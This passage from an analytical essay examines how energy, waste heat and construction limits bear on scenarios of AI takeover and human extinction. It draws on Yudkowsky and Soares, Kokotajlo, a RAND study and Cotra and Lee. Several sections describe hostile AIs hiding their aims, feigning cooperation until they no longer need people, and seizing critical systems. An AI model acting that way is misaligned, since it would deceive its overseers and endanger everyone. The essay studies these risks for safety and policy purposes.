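The limits cast doubt on the story's pace, but a slower version would still be deadly. Even with yearly doubling, waste heat would warm the sea surface by 10 °C in little more than a decade.

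Yudkowsky and Soares would not regard a flaw in this ending as a refutation. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they say that the story isn't a prediction and that the outcome is easier to foresee than the path. They also accept that physics eventually stops runaway growth. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, a sympathetic discussion of the book, they compare an AI that keeps improving itself to a supernova, which doesn't become infinitely hot but does become hot enough to vaporise nearby planets. But even if many paths could lead to the same outcome, each needs enough time and energy, so their argument is strongest where it relies on steps that need little of either.

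### A thousandfold rise in energy use

Some forecasters expect energy use to rise a thousandfold soon after AI can do most human work. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil (2023) debated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could then do entirely remotely. Their median estimates ranged from about 4 years for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, to 40 years for Ege Erdil. A reader noticed that Kokotajlo seemed to expect a thousandfold rise in energy use four years after AI reached that level, which would put the rise in the early 2030s.

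A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, so the industry would have to double about every five months. Binder's estimates for an economy redesigned around cheap robot labour include that pace, but he expects the first doubling to take four years, which would take up Kokotajlo's whole interval. A thousandfold rise would also require 19 petawatts of power, three times the most that solar panels on all of Earth's land could supply. The last doublings would need fusion, panels at sea or collectors in space. If all of that power added heat to the planet, the climate simulations used earlier suggest more than 20 °C of eventual warming.

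One commenter on *AI Timelines* put the chance of a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%, pointing out that energy use had taken a century to rise tenfold and that a power plant takes 5 to 10 years to build. Another replied that a million superintelligences in command of an obedient nation might design a much faster-growing economy. The historical record is weak evidence here, because growth has always depended on the supply of workers. Construction time is a better objection, because the forecast depends on building very quickly as well as on clever design. By the delay formula given earlier, to meet Kokotajlo's schedule each unit of capital would have to reproduce its own value about 10,000 times a year if plants took five years to build, or about four times a year if they took six months.

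Yet Kokotajlo expects AI to gain "overpower ability", enough to defeat humanity, before the energy arrives and soon after it can do nearly all remote work. To reach that point, AI would need to do original research, but it would not need advanced robots or an economy that had already replaced its workers. He guessed that AI would become able to do nearly all remote work, overpower humanity and do nearly all jobs all in the same year, possibly the same month. Actually automating those jobs would take longer, and a group of hostile AIs might wait to kill people until it no longer needed them.

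If he is right about the order, an error in his energy forecast does not mean that people lose control any later. Holden Karnofsky makes a similar case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They would rely on their numbers and skill, and could begin without building anything on Earth.

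### RAND's three threats

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, starts with what it would take to kill everyone. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they were testing the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

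They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They judged that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Disease seemed a plausible route to extinction, but killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Isolated communities would therefore be the main obstacle to extinction by disease. They thought climate change could cause extinction only if an AI released the potent greenhouse gases described earlier.

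The three researchers concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after people were gone. The last is necessary because some people would survive the initial attack, and the AI would have to keep acting as society collapsed. The researchers also expected such a threat to develop slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

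Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and he considers the catastrophe highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting potent greenhouse gases, watching for new diseases and investing in AI safety research. The Sociable reports that the study still found AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

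### An AI in control need not hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question, because a conqueror rarely has to kill a whole population. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. If an AI could take control with similarly limited force, it could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also objected that an AI much smarter than RAND's researchers would not be limited to the three threats they had listed.

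The Dutch example supports only part of this reply. It shows that people can lose control of their country without losing many lives, but the Netherlands regained its independence five years later because other countries defeated Germany. The Observatory assumes that an AI's control would last. That assumption is reasonable for a system that ran every army and factory, since no outside power would be left to defeat it, but an AI might take over much less than that.

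Still, the reply weakens RAND's argument from slowness. People could interrupt a ten-year plan if they controlled the mines, ports and power stations, but they would be less likely to succeed if the AI did.

| Scenario | When people lose control | When the planet changes | What the limits slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | While the AI still depends on people | After it has its own factories and generators | Heating the ocean |
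| Thousandfold energy use | Soon after AI can do nearly all remote work | Several years later | Energy growth, especially the last doublings |
| RAND's greenhouse gases | Possibly not until the gases are in the air | While some people are still helping, knowingly or not | Mining, production and warming |

### Whether a slower catastrophe is safer

The limits may seem to suggest that people would stop an AI-run industry from changing the planet, because the change would take years and instruments and satellites would reveal it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thinks people would have time to stop a malevolent AI. He told The Spectator that deploying robots takes much longer than anyone imagines, and pointed to self-driving cars, which were supposed to be everywhere by 2020.

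The argument assumes that people can still act during the delay. This is plausible for the greenhouse gases in RAND's scenario, because making enough of them would take years and governments could close the factories if they still controlled them. It is also plausible for an industrial explosion run by people, who might dislike its effects and vote to slow it down.

In the Sable story, the premise fails before the planet begins to change, but it could also fail without a visible takeover. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks people could lose power either quickly, to a rogue AI, or gradually. In a gradual loss, officials might still hold meetings and sign orders while depending on AI systems for information about the industry they were supposed to regulate. A ten-year delay would help them little unless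 they could check that information and enforce their orders.

Delay could still help after a takeover. Rival AIs might come into conflict, a system might break down, or people might find a way to regain some control. We can hope for these outcomes, but they do not justify treating a ten-year delay as a ten-year safety margin.

The limits make one kind of fast catastrophe unlikely, in which an ordinary industry ruins the climate within weeks while governments are still in charge. This gives governments more time to act before a takeover, when action would matter most.

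### Ruin as a by-product

Soares thinks environmental ruin could follow a takeover without anyone intending it. He told Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He and Yudkowsky write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that the most likely outcome is an AI that consumes the Earth for resources. Laura Hiscott's *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains their comparison with orangutans, whose forests people destroy because they want the land, not because they hate the animals.

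Vermeer, by contrast, writes that none of his extinction scenarios could happen by accident. He is probably right about the greenhouse gases, because ordinary growth does not require hundreds of millions of tonnes of them. But his team did not analyse waste heat or the loss of farmland, and an industry could cause both just by growing. Their list of four capabilities therefore does not settle whether extinction could be accidental. An AI would not need extinction as a goal if it released 6.6 petawatts of new heat for some other purpose, though it would still need to keep its industry running without people.

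One premise of the by-product argument is that the AI would always want more energy. An AI that wanted only to keep a data centre the size of Sable's running would need about 250 megawatts. Warming the planet by 10 °C takes about 26 million times as much power, so the AI would need an aim that extra energy still served at that scale. An AI with many aims might well have at least one like this, such as solving ever harder problems or guarding against every possible rival. An AI with modest aims might also expand to keep up with competitors.

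The argument also assumes that an AI would give human survival no weight, or too little to matter. Yudkowsky addresses this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the light. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77, and points out that Arnault would refuse.

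The comparison shows that an AI might not spare Earth even if it would lose little by doing so, but it doesn't show that an AI would refuse. Even slight concern for people could outweigh so small a loss. People have destroyed a great deal of orangutan habitat, but they have also set aside about a sixth of the world's land as protected areas. Physics shows how little an AI would give up by sparing Earth, but whether it would care even that much depends on how its designers trained it and what aims it ended up with.

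### Why an AI might hold back

Even an AI that didn't care about people might avoid overheating the planet, because machines run less efficiently in warmer surroundings. But moderate warming would reduce their efficiency only slightly.

| Effect on machines | 10 °C warmer | Surface at 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Output of ordinary silicon solar panels | down 3–4% | down about 30% |
| Efficiency of an ideal heat engine with a source at 527 °C | down 2% | down 17% |
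| Least energy needed to erase a bit of information | up 3% | up 30% |

The first row assumes that panels lose 0.3 to 0.4% of their output for each degree of warming. The other two follow from thermodynamics and start from today's average surface temperature of 15 °C. Ten degrees of warming would be a catastrophe for people but would reduce machines' performance by only a few per cent. Ordinary chips become unreliable at around 100 °C, so hot surroundings would eventually force an AI to refrigerate or redesign its computers. A purely selfish AI would therefore have little reason to stop the warming until long after people were in danger.

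The option of expanding into space is a stronger reason for an AI-run industry to limit its growth on Earth. The Sun emits more than two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and machines far from the planet can shed their heat without warming it. If the industry kept the warming from its own heat on Earth to 1 °C, it could use about 0.66 petawatts of heat-adding power there, which is 35 times present energy use, or about five doublings. Most of its later growth could take place in space.

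A less restrained industry might use ten times as much power on Earth and initially send ten times as much equipment into space. If both space industries then grew at the same rate, the larger one would be ahead by only 3.3 doublings. Restraint would delay the AI's expansion by a little over three years if its industry doubled every year, or about seven weeks if it doubled every two weeks.

That delay may be trivial for an AI that expects to last for millions of years, but it could be decisive for one racing a rival to the asteroids. An AI might also be less patient if it feared human resistance. *Book Review* lists the chance of people using nuclear weapons or building a competing superintelligence among the reasons an AI might not leave them alone.

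Moving industry into space would not protect Earth indefinitely, because enough collectors around the Sun would reduce the sunlight reaching the planet. By the linear rule, a 5% loss of sunlight would eventually cool Earth by about 9 °C. An AI that spared Earth from waste heat would therefore also have to choose later to leave some sunlight for it. By then, that would mean giving up the few parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output that Yudkowsky calculated.

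### While machines still need people

An AI's best reason to avoid harming people would be that it still needed them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand its own mines, factories and power plants without human labour. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist, gives a median estimate of 50 years and less than a 10% chance within 20.

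Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most remaining tasks, much as language models learned to write essays and code at around the same time. She thinks today's humanoids are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. Lee worries about robots' hands, repairs and cost. He notes that sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't. He also points out that chip factories depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every chip worker vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will pay to train AI on this kind of work, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by experiment.

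She guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If she is right, people have a lot of bargaining power in principle. An AI that damaged harvests would starve its own workforce, and refusals by workers in a few essential industries could halt its expansion. But workers could use this power only if they knew what they were supporting and acted together. Many would have good reasons to keep working, since an AI might pay well and hide its purpose, and workers in some countries might continue after those in others stopped.

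People would lose leverage before an AI could do without them entirely. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing defectors or coerced workers might meet that need. An AI that needed people could promise to protect farmland in return for their labour, but it would have less reason to keep the promise once robots could do the work. Any agreement would have to be enforced by something other than the AI's need for labour, such as independent human control of power supplies.

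Kokotajlo suggests that hostile AIs might wait until they no longer needed people, so they could appear cooperative for years. Good behaviour during this period would therefore be weak evidence of good intentions. People would do best to secure their control before the AIs became self-sufficient, even if they had seen no harm from them.

How automation proceeds will partly determine whether measurements of the planet would give warning in time. If general-purpose robots take over nearly every task within a short period, as Cotra expects, the fastest growth may begin only when people are no longer needed. Lee thinks it more likely that machines will do 95 to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people. If workers could all move into the remaining tasks, production could grow 20- to 100-fold before labour ran short. If energy use grew in step with production and all of it added heat, the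 waste heat should become measurable at about 13 times present energy use, while people were still essential. The planet would eventually warm by about 0.6 °C with 20-fold growth and 2.9 °C with 100-fold growth.

Cotra wants researchers to count the people needed at each stage of AI production, from mines to chip factories, and track how that number changes. Such a count could show people losing bargaining power years before any change in the air or ocean.
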